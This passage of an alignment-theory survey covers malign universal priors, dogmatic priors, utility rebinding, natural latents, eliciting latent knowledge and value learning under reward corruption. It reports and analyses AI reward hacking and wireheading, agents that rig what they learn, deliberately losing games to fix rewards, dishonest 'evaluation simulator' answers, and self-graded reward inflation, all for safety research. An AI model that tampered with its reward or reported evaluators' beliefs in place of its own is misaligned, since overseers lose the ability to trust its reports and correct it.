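The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The reasoners have to understand what the prior will predict without the computing power to run it, so the argument only works if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. One reply was that such differences are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. That makes a difference plausible for ordinary calculations, but the universal prior is incomputable, so the reasoners would have to approximate it.

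Wyeth, who had been sceptical, moved some way towards Christiano's view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction doesn't take into account that it runs on a computer in the universe it is predicting, so its prior leaves out a fact that would help to locate the data. Wyeth thinks this omission might let malign reasoners influence its predictions, but still has many reservations. One is that universes with different inhabitants would have to coordinate, or at least push in a common direction, to have a predictable influence. Xu had suggested that 100 equally influential universes could each try to influence the predictions with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfere with each other.

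The most obvious fix is to limit running time, since malign programs have to simulate entire histories. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a uniform prior over programs below a fixed length and running time, which keeps a version of the error bound. Another replied that the limit would usually exclude accurate simulations of our universe too. The best remaining predictor would then be some fast program, which might have its own goals and be able to wait for the right moment to make an error.

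Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic research programme, doubts that Solomonoff's prior is the root of the problem. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the same danger threatens any sufficiently powerful agent that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses directly predict its own percepts. Such hypotheses need rules connecting the world to the agent's sensors, and malign hypotheses can include these rules with less added complexity. Kosoy proposes a physicalist theory as a remedy, in which hypotheses describe the world without giving the agent a special place in it. A commenter suggested that an agent could stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an agent that stops at every small conflict will always stop, while one that tolerates small doubts will follow the malign hypotheses, because it assigns them overwhelming probability.

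LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list last edited in February 2026, includes posts on several sides of the debate. One post accepts that the prior is malign but denies that this matters much. No side has proved a theorem about how much weight malign programs hold. Christiano himself considers it possible, but not likely, that the argument applies to the advanced AI systems people will build.

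### Dogmatic priors

In their 2015 paper on bad universal priors, Leike and Hutter proved that a prior can mislead an agent even if it contains no reasoners. For example, an agent might have two buttons. In the true environment, the left button always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right always gives 1. In a second environment, which we can call Hell, the left button also gives 0.5, but pressing the right button even once makes every later reward 0.

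Suppose Hell's program on the agent's universal machine is 7 bits shorter than the true environment's. Hell then has 128 times the weight of the true environment, whose share of the total is 1/129. With n steps to go, always pressing left earns 0.5n for certain. Always pressing right earns n with probability 1/129 and nothing otherwise, an average of less than 0.008n. The agent therefore presses left. Both environments give 0.5 for pressing left, so the shares don't change, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step.

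In the earlier two-button example, a long enough horizon made the right button worth trying, because a disappointing result lost the agent only one step's reward. Here a longer horizon doesn't help, since the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. The agent would try the right button only if the true environment's share were above one half.

Leike and Hutter call a prior of this kind dogmatic, and their theorem generalises the two-button example to any computable policy π. For any threshold ε above 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows π as long as the expected value of doing so stays above ε. They construct this prior by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π and gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. The threshold is needed because an agent with almost nothing to lose will risk departing from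 π. In the example, the agent would try the right button if the left one gave a reward of less than 1/129 per step.

Even if a designer specified exactly what people want, the agent could still end up never watering a plant. If it maximised a utility function over the state of the world, an environment in which every departure from π led to the lowest possible utility would have the same effect.

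The prior in the proof is contrived, and a designer would be unlikely to choose it by accident. But it is hard to say which universal machines are safe. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that more data won't always make the choice of machine harmless, because the computable approximations anyone would have to use don't always converge.

Malign reasoners could exploit an agent's avoidance of untried actions. A hypothesis that predicts a reward for obedience loses credibility when the reward fails to arrive, but Wyeth observes that a threat may remain credible for longer because an obedient agent never tests it. A designer could make the agent occasionally try the right button regardless of its beliefs. This would soon correct the agent's mistake in the true environment, but in Hell the agent would lose all future reward on the first trial.

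## Finding the thing to be valued inside a learned model (from 2015)

A designer can avoid searching unlabelled programs for tomatoes by writing the agent's first model by hand. Each state of that model has a known meaning, so the designer can give it a utility directly. But when the agent learns enough to replace this model with a better one, the new model's states have no utilities yet. Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

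### Translating a utility function

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a further table gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The agent has a utility function U on the states of its old model but now believes a new one. The method looks for a map φ that gives each new state s a probability distribution over the old states z. The utility of s is then an average:

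U′(s) = Σ φ(z | s) · U(z), summed over the old states z.

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map, from the old states to the new ones. Together, the maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts for that action. The sensor readings should also match. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

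The test case is an agent in a corridor of four cells whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the map the search found. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

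| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if only the right end counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if each cell further right is worth more | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The result is sensible, but the method is partly arbitrary. The search was run ten times from random maps and got stuck at several different solutions, of which this was the best. The total also weights a wrong sensor reading and a wrong movement equally, and a different weighting could favour a different map. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

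It also uses only the structure of the two models and ignores what their states represent. This was deliberate, because the names of states shouldn't matter. But the tomato plant and the looped film in the earlier example have the same cycle of three states and the same outputs. An agent that valued the ripe tomato and then came to believe in the film would match each frame to a stage of the plant's life with no mismatch, and would then value the film.

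Thomas Colthurst (2013) objected that a translated utility function can be well defined but wrong. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and discovers that there are a hundred. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, moving from 90 to 99 gains the agent nothing. Colthurst would prefer a utility that rises smoothly. A commenter replied that φ gives probabilities, so the translated utility can rise smoothly, as it does in the last row of the table. But whether it should depends on what the designer wanted. Colthurst therefore proposed giving the agent "meta-preferences" about which utility functions are plausible, for example that they are smooth, symmetrical or simple, though the designer would have to get these right as well.

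### The diamond maximiser

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses a problem that removes most of the other difficulties. The task is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if it ran on an unrealistically large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The utility of a whole history is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this arrangement. An early version mistakenly required three neighbours, as in graphite, until a reader pointed out the error.

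Nobody has to explain human values to such an agent, so the problem shows which difficulties would remain even for a simple goal. Yudkowsky also describes an easier version, in which the agent's computer is separate from the rest of the world and no other agent tries to predict it. The main remaining difficulty is finding the diamonds in the agent's model. In a comment, Christiano doubted that the diamond problem is much easier than the one people really care about.

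A thought experiment called AIXI-atomic shows how an obvious solution fails. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclear or quantum physics. They build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms, instead of arbitrary programs. Each universe contains one indestructible computer for the agent, and the agent knows how light falling on its simulated webcam turns into data. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others, so it never has to interpret unlabelled memory.

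AIXI-atomic then receives data from quantum experiments in the real universe. De Blanc's agent could move to a new model, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because all its hypotheses describe universes made of classical atoms. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. Under this hypothesis, a diamond on the laboratory bench is a pattern in the computer's memory. The pattern contains no type-6 objects, so the agent gives it no value and values only diamonds in the outer universe, where the computer stands.

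Suppose one plan would make a tonne of diamond in the laboratory. Another would make none there, but has one chance in a billion of adding a gram to the outer universe. The agent values the first plan at zero and the second at a billionth of a gram, so it chooses the second. It is hard to guess what such a plan would involve. The agent might still cause harm, since it could gather resources to improve its chances.

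Correcting the agent's beliefs would not be enough. Imagine another agent that gives the quantum universe a probability of 0.999 and the giant computer 0.001, but whose utility function gives every quantum universe the same value c. If D(a) is the amount of outer diamond that action a would produce under the giant-computer hypothesis, the expected utility of a is

0.999 · c + 0.001 · D(a).

The first term is the same for every action, so this agent makes the same choices as AIXI-atomic. It believes in quantum physics but acts as though only the giant computer mattered.

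### Rebinding the goal

If a sensible agent that wanted diamonds learned nuclear physics, it would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and it would then count those nuclei. This step is called utility rebinding, and in 2015 nobody had a candidate formula for it.

Rebinding can also require a judgement about values. An agent that has just discovered neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky knew about isotopes, so his definition settles this in advance. People face a similar question when they ask whether a chimpanzee is a person. They have valued whole human minds, and now have to decide how to value a creature with some of the parts. An agent could ask its programmers such questions, but it would have to find the programmers in its new model, and "programmer" may need rebinding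 too.

One suggestion is to write the hypotheses in a richer language than dynamic Bayesian networks, one that describes objects, their causes and categories of similar objects. The hope is that the simplest description of the world in this language would already contain diamond as a category. The designer would still have to find that category among perhaps a million others. A recognition program could look for diamond's structure, such as objects that have six similar parts and each bond to four others of their kind, and the agent could rerun the program whenever its model changed.

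The language would also have to describe the same thing at several levels. An engineer thinks of a wing as a shape when calculating its lift and as atoms when studying corrosion. An agent that found a more efficient way to represent diamonds would face the rebinding problem long before it discovered new physics.

Another idea is to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This definition is vulnerable to the malign hypotheses of the universal prior. A distant civilisation could simulate many agents that receive the same pictures, and the agent might conclude that the civilisation is the pictures' most probable cause.

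### Values defined in a person's own model

The diamond problem assumes that the designer can define a diamond, but most of what people value has no such definition. John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are a function of latent variables, which are things in people's models of the world that they can't observe directly. For instance, people want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. Happiness is a variable in their model, and they want its true value to be high, not just their estimate of it.

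Wentworth represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent with a causal model, who chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in this person's utility function. Some of the person's variables may correspond to nothing. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, which an AI built to help cannot measure because ghosts do not exist. In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) distinguishes such cases from those in which a model only becomes more detailed, as when physicists found that atoms have parts, and holds that each kind needs its own method.

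Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem. If an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds, they may rank a world with a hidden massacre as highly as one without, because the pictures don't show it. If the AI asks them to rank its possible actions instead, they have to predict the results with their own model, which may be wrong or may not cover the action at all. For example, the model of someone who lived before modern science would have no variables for genetic engineering. The AI therefore makes bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but the person's utility function may be undefined if it uses its own.

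Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that designers should not impose a translation from outside. People have often found that something they valued was not part of the real world, and they have views about how to deal with that. An AI should learn how they would want to deal with it on reflection. It should also learn which beliefs they would endorse, since otherwise it might base its plans on beliefs they have good reason to distrust. This approach relies partly on people's considered judgement, as Christiano's 2012 proposal does. But to learn from what people say, the AI would still need to know what their words refer to.

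### Natural latents

In some cases a translation is bound to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, describe two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They predict the same observations with the same probabilities, but each explains them with a hidden variable of their own, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). In other words, Λ accounts for everything that the two parts have in common.
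- **Redundancy.** Each part alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λᴬ, then they share the information in Λᴬ. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information. For the converse, Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, because the two are trivially independent once either is known. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob picks, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

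A coin example illustrates the theorem when redundancy is only approximate. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one of two types, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of tosses, and Alice's variable is the type. Mediation holds exactly because the batches are independent once the type is known. Redundancy depends on how well a single batch reveals the type. Uncertainty about the type is measured in bits, with one bit meaning that both types are equally likely. The theorem limits the uncertainty left after learning Bob's variable to twice the uncertainty left after seeing one batch.

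| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty about the type after one batch | Most that can remain given Bob's variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 9 | 0.005 bits | 0.009 bits |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing when each batch has only one toss. With nine tosses in each batch, anyone who knows Bob's description of the coin can work out Alice's type almost perfectly, whether Bob describes the coin by its shape, its maker or the result of the first batch.

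Wentworth and Lorell's example from physics is temperature, which can be determined from any small region of a gas in equilibrium and explains what distant regions have in common. Diamond may be similar, since the arrangement of atoms can be determined from any grain of a crystal and explains why the grains resemble one another. A new physical theory that accounts for the resemblance would then have to contain the old concept in some form, which is part of what rebinding needs. The theorem proves only that a function from the new variable to the old one exists, so the agents still have to find it.

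There may also be no natural latent to find. *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* (2024) extends the idea to ideal predictors that compress data into short programs. Each program has one part shared by all examples of a thing and another that records the details of each example. If the shared parts of two predictors' programs meet versions of the two conditions, a short program can convert one shared part into the other. A customer and a bartender could then agree on what counts as the same drink after pointing at a few glasses. But the result assumes that they use the same universal machine and already divide the room into the same drinks.

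The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions, and approximate agreement is not enough. In *natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is nearly certain that the channel copies its input, and Bob that its output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^(−50), so roughly 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them. Alice's natural latent contains all million bits, while Bob's contains nothing and meets both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The post offers a partial repair, which constructs the latents by resampling each variable given the others, but its error bound grows with the number of variables. Two AIXI agents with different universal machines would also agree only approximately, so the theorem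 does not directly apply to them.

Natural latents can't always distinguish a tomato from its photograph, either. An exact natural latent is a function of X₁, so if X₁ and X₂ are two camera images, its value is the same whether the camera faces real tomatoes or a perfect picture of them. For the latent to capture the difference, X₁ and X₂ would each have to include something the picture doesn't reproduce, such as the smell of the plants.

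### Training an agent to report what it knows

An agent may not report the right variable even when its model contains it. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the task of training an AI to report it "eliciting latent knowledge". Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalised the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) and proved a limit on what training can achieve.

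Friedl and colleagues describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables that also marks the agent's decisions and its utility. The agent answers questions about the variables. An answer is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's model. The developers can base rewards only on what they observe, so an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's best guess. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of conditions if it acts optimally in all of them. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the world and that each question clearly refers to one of them, so nothing needs translating.

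Friedl and colleagues use the example of an agent that checks computer code, but the greenhouse works equally well. Suppose the question is whether the tomatoes are ripe, and the evaluator looks at the camera image. Nobody hangs a photograph in front of the camera during training. One agent reports what it believes about the tomatoes, and another, which they call an evaluation simulator, reports what the evaluator will believe.

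| Situation | Evaluator's guess | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ripe tomatoes | Ripe | Ripe | Ripe |
| Training, unripe tomatoes | Unripe | Unripe | Unripe |
| Later, a photograph hides unripe tomatoes | Ripe | Unripe | Ripe |

Both agents earn full reward throughout training. The main theorem generalises this case. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, and the training method does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions. The method may then produce the evaluation simulator.

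Mistakes during training make the problem worse. If photographs fooled the evaluator in 5% of the training cases and the agent could recognise those cases, honesty would earn 95% of the possible reward and simulating the evaluator would earn 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest. Their proof relies on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) also presents. If an agent performs nearly optimally under every local change to its environment, its behaviour determines an approximately correct causal model of whatever affects its utility. The agent therefore knows that the tomatoes are unripe when it calls them ripe. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's decision affects only its own utility, a condition that fits an agent that only answers questions.

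The word "impossibility" in the title could mislead. The main theorem doesn't show how often training would produce a simulator, and it relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods are not indifferent. They may favour simpler networks, for example, and reporting the state of the tomatoes could be either simpler or more complex than predicting what an evaluator will think of them. The theorem does show that perfect feedback on the agent's answers can't determine whether training produces an honest agent or a simulator, so a guarantee of honesty would have to come from something else.

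### Whether the two results conflict

The theorem that guarantees translation is compatible with the one that rules out guaranteed honesty because the two concern different steps. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether one agent's variable is a function of another's. Friedl and colleagues assume that the variables already match and ask which of them will determine the agent's answers. In the greenhouse, both agents may have an accurate variable for ripeness, but the evaluation simulator also has a variable for the evaluator's opinion, and its answers depend on that variable.

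The conditions of the two theorems also rarely hold for the same variable. If ripeness were a natural latent and the evaluator always saw one of the parts that determine it, the evaluator could in principle work out the answer and would have no reason to make mistakes, so the main impossibility theorem would not apply. That theorem applies when the evaluator sees too little or can't interpret what it sees, which is when people most need the AI's help.

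Natural latents might still help with honesty, because the impossibility results cover only training that depends on behaviour. If developers could find the variable for ripeness inside a network, they could reward answers that agree with it, and would no longer be indifferent between the two agents. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such feedback. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives some reason to expect the variable to exist, provided that the network's predictions match people's closely enough. Neither paper gives a method for finding it.

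Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI's model contains nothing that corresponds to the question, it is unclear even what an honest answer means. An agent that knows there are no ghosts can say so when someone asks whether the ghosts are happy, but it can't work out from that what the person would now want it to do.

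## Learning the goal from evidence the agent can influence (from 2016)

If nobody can write down the right utility function, a designer can have the agent treat it as unknown and infer it from evidence. Daniel Dewey formalised this approach, called value learning, in 2011. But the agent's actions affect the evidence it receives. From 2016, researchers studied whether such an agent would influence that evidence to learn a goal that is easy to satisfy.

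### Dewey's value learner

Dewey proposed value learning as an alternative to maximising reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal reward maximiser rewires its reward channel as soon as it can, if doing so yields more reward than it could get by doing its task as intended.

Dewey's agent maximises an average over candidate utility functions instead. After history h, it picks

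arg max{a} Σ{h′} P(h′ | h a) · Σ{u} P(u | h′) · u(h′),

where h′ runs over the complete histories that might follow action a, given the agent's own later choices. The first probability says how likely a future is. The second says how likely each utility function u would be to be the right one, given everything the agent would have seen by then.

The forum post *value learners and wireheading* motivates this rule with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and phoning first to ask subtracts 0.1. Phoning is worth 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.5, so the drone phones. The agent sees value in learning only if it judges the future by the beliefs it will have later. If the drone used its present beliefs, a delivery to either place would be worth 0.5, and phoning first would reduce that to 0.4.

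The same feature can give the drone a reason to cheat. Suppose a delivery to the office is worth only 0.3 because of traffic. Phoning then has an expected value of 0.65, before subtracting the cost of the call. If P(u | h′) treats any text message as evidence, the drone can send itself the message "I'm at home" and expect a value of 1. A better rule would ignore messages the drone wrote itself.

Dewey's formula doesn't include such a rule, so the designer has to supply P(u | h′). Solomonoff's method can't supply it, because it tests hypotheses by their predictions, and a utility function predicts nothing until someone specifies how the agent's percepts depend on which utility function is right. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the extreme case, an "uninformed" reward function, which has zero mutual information with both the environment and the true reward. One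 example is a neural network that is meant to learn a reward function from human feedback but has received none. An agent can optimise such a function, but the objective is arbitrary.

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out conditions under which an agent that is still learning its values has a motive to choose them itself, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive.

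### Reward as evidence

In 2016 Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, in which a value learner takes the reward signal as its evidence. Trainers would give rewards as before, but the agent would use them to learn which utility function the trainers have in mind.

In the model, the agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s and a reward reading r. The agent's beliefs about the world, B, cover any tampering with the sensor and give the probabilities B(s | a) and B(r | s). Its beliefs about the goal, C, give each candidate utility function u a prior probability C(u), under the assumption that the correct function produces the reading, r = u(s). A reading therefore rules out every function that gives the state a different score.

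Without a further restriction, this agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. Every function consistent with the reading r gives the state a score of r, so the average score is also r, and the agent does best by making r as high as possible.

One of Everitt and Hutter's examples is a chess-playing agent with two candidate utility functions. The first is the right one.

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
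|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose the game on purpose and fix its reward reading at 1. That reading contradicts u₁, which predicts −1, so only u₂ remains consistent with the evidence. Under u₂ a lost game is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 under either function. The agent therefore chooses to lose and becomes certain that its trainers wanted it to lose.

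Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if, in every state s it might lead to and for every reading r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The right-hand side is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give s the score r. The agent must expect the same readings from its model of the world as from its beliefs about the goal. After losing without tampering, it expects −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, and the two sides match. If it has fixed the reading at 1, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 1/3, so the rule forbids the action without the designer having to list the ways of tampering.

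The rule also removes the motive. For a permitted action, the readings arrive with exactly the probabilities that C predicts, and averaging the updated beliefs over those readings gives back the prior C(u). The value of the action is then

V(a) = Σ{s} B(s | a) · Σ{u} C(u) · u(s).

The reading r no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Losing is worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. In a simulation with 20 states and ten utility functions, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where it observed the highest reward. For most settings, the rule restricted the other agent to states with an undisturbed sensor.

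The result depends on several assumptions:

1. Where nobody has tampered with the sensor, the reading equals the true utility of the state.
2. B and C agree in those states. Designers could arrange this by observing the agent in a few states they know to be safe and calculating C(u) from its expectations there. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough.
3. Tampering takes deliberate effort, so an agent with no motive for it won't do it. The rule itself permits some tampering. A device that reverses the sign of every reading is allowed in the neutral position, where both functions predict 0.
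4. No likely candidate function values the tampering itself. A function that scores a state by whatever the sensor shows fits every possible reading, so evidence can never eliminate it.
5. The agent acts only once. Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions for later work.

The fourth assumption brings back the camera hypothesis from the magic-box example. Everitt and Hutter thought such functions might have too little prior weight to matter, but did not prove it.

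The rule implies that an action cannot shift the agent's beliefs about its goal on average, though a particular observation still can. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) imposes a similar condition on an agent that refines its values by thinking about its options in more detail. The agent's current valuation of an act must equal the valuation it expects to have after thinking. Thinking can still be worthwhile because it can help the agent choose between acts. Suppose two acts are both valued at 0.5, and thinking will revise the first to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The first act's expected value is still 0.5, but the agent can take the first act if its value rises and the second if it falls, for an average of 0.65.

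### When the agent doesn't know which rewards are wrong

Value reinforcement learning needs an agent that can tell which of its readings to distrust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what happens when it can't. In their model each state s has a true reward ṙ, but the agent observes

r̂ = c(s, ṙ),

where the corruption function c is unknown. It covers deliberate wireheading and also ordinary mistakes. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent had learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again while losing every race. Its observed reward was high, but the reward its designers had in mind was close to zero. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the environment.

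They first prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Suppose a household robot's reward sensor reads 1 when the robot stands in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. These readings may be accurate, or water may have damaged the sensor and reversed them. If the robot spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − f per step if the readings are accurate and f if they are reversed. One of these losses is at least ½, and no policy can lose more than 1 per step. More experience doesn't help, because the robot gets the same readings in both cases.

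Some restrictions on the environment do not prevent large losses. Suppose that at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can move freely and stay wherever it likes. Everitt and colleagues construct environments of this kind, with n possibly corrupt states, where a reward maximiser can still lose 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 out of a possible 1 when n is 100. Value learning alone does not solve the problem. For almost every prior, an agent that treats readings purely as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much, because it settles on the state that looks best given the evidence, and that state is corrupt in one of the environments it can't rule out.

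### Cross-checking the evidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower distorts the robot's sensor so that it gives a high reading, the robot can't detect the error from anything it sees elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to let the agent learn about one state while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

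Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of them distorts information, and rewards are 0 or 1. An ordinary agent, which observes only the reward of the room it is in, reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. This excludes only the case where both readings are wrong, so three of the four possible reward functions remain. An agent that receives reports about both rooms in each room gets the same report twice, "kitchen 0, shower 1". The report could be wrong only if both rooms distorted information, so the agent can be certain it is correct.

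If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the reports are guaranteed to be right, so five reports are enough when two states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues expect stories about human life, or careful evaluations by people in a laboratory, to meet this condition. Watching a supervisor act often doesn't meet it, because the supervisor's actions reveal only the value of states the supervisor can easily reach.

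The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. A person who misjudges showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote would confirm it. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens if the agent can change the corruption function, as an agent with a delusion box can.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models use such evidence when they have it. The models read the record of a game with two buttons, in which a reporter states the reward from each press. After the fourth round, the buttons might swap rewards, the reporter might start to report the opposite of every result, or both or neither might happen. An honest reporter after a swap gives exactly the same reports as a lying reporter without one. The prompt then adds one verified result alongside the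 reporter's claim about it. Since a reporter who starts lying never stops, this is enough to tell the two cases apart.

| Model | Lying reporter identified | Honest reporter called a liar, no swap | Honest reporter called a liar, after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | over 99% | 26% | 48% |

The 38% is the strongest evidence of a bias, because the same model answered all of those questions correctly when the prompt stated the answer. After a swap, the two larger models sometimes misread even the stated answer. Irrelevant details also affected the verdicts. The Qwen models cleared honest reporters more often when the verified result came from round 5 than from round 6, and Llama's verdict depended on which letter stood for "honest". Everitt and colleagues' theorem guarantees that enough evidence exists, but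 an agent with this bias would discard good feedback. These older models had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning, so a current model that can reason first may do much better.

### Choosing at random among good options

Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest weakening the agent's optimisation. A quantilising agent, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor, visits every state, collects those with an observed reward of at least δ, and picks one at random. A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to pick a corrupt state but admits states with less reward. If q of the n states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), and the regret per step is then at most

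1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. The bound holds only if at least half the states give a reward of ½ or more, at least a tenth give 0.9 or more, and so on.

They tested the idea in a small grid of tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1 each. The table gives average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. The softmax version chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, but doesn't always choose the highest.

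| Agent | One goal tile: observed | One goal tile: true | Four goal tiles: observed | Four goal tiles: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did far better with four goal tiles, but their results varied widely between runs. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, which worked best with four goal tiles and worst with one. The grid has too few good tiles to meet the theorem's condition, so the bound doesn't apply.

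Whether quantilising would help elsewhere depends on how common the corrupt options are. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent could give up the extra score and choose among many winning strategies. Wireheading might yield far more reward than doing the intended task, but it probably requires a rare sequence of actions, which a random choice would usually miss.

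Language models can fail in the same way as Q-learning. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports an experiment where models graded their own answers during training. When the grade determined the reward, the reward quickly rose to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed low. When the models graded themselves but the grade did not affect the reward, reward and accuracy stayed linked. So the inflation came from the models' control over their reward, not from self-grading alone. The paper also suggests that a capable enough model might learn the task and inflate its grades at the same time, which would make the problem harder to detect by looking for poor answers.

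### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The corruption function in the 2017 model is fixed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) returned to agents that can influence what they learn. It defines a learning process as any rule P(u | h) that assigns probabilities to utility functions after a complete history h, and it defines two good properties for such a process.

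A process is **uninfluenceable** if the right utility function depends only on the environment μ, and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in:

P(u | h) = Σ{μ} P(u | μ) · P(μ | h).

A process is **riggable** if the agent can change what it expects to learn. Let ū(h) be the average of the utility functions after history h, weighted by P(u | h). The process is unriggable if, from every point in the interaction, the expected value of ū(h) is the same for every policy.

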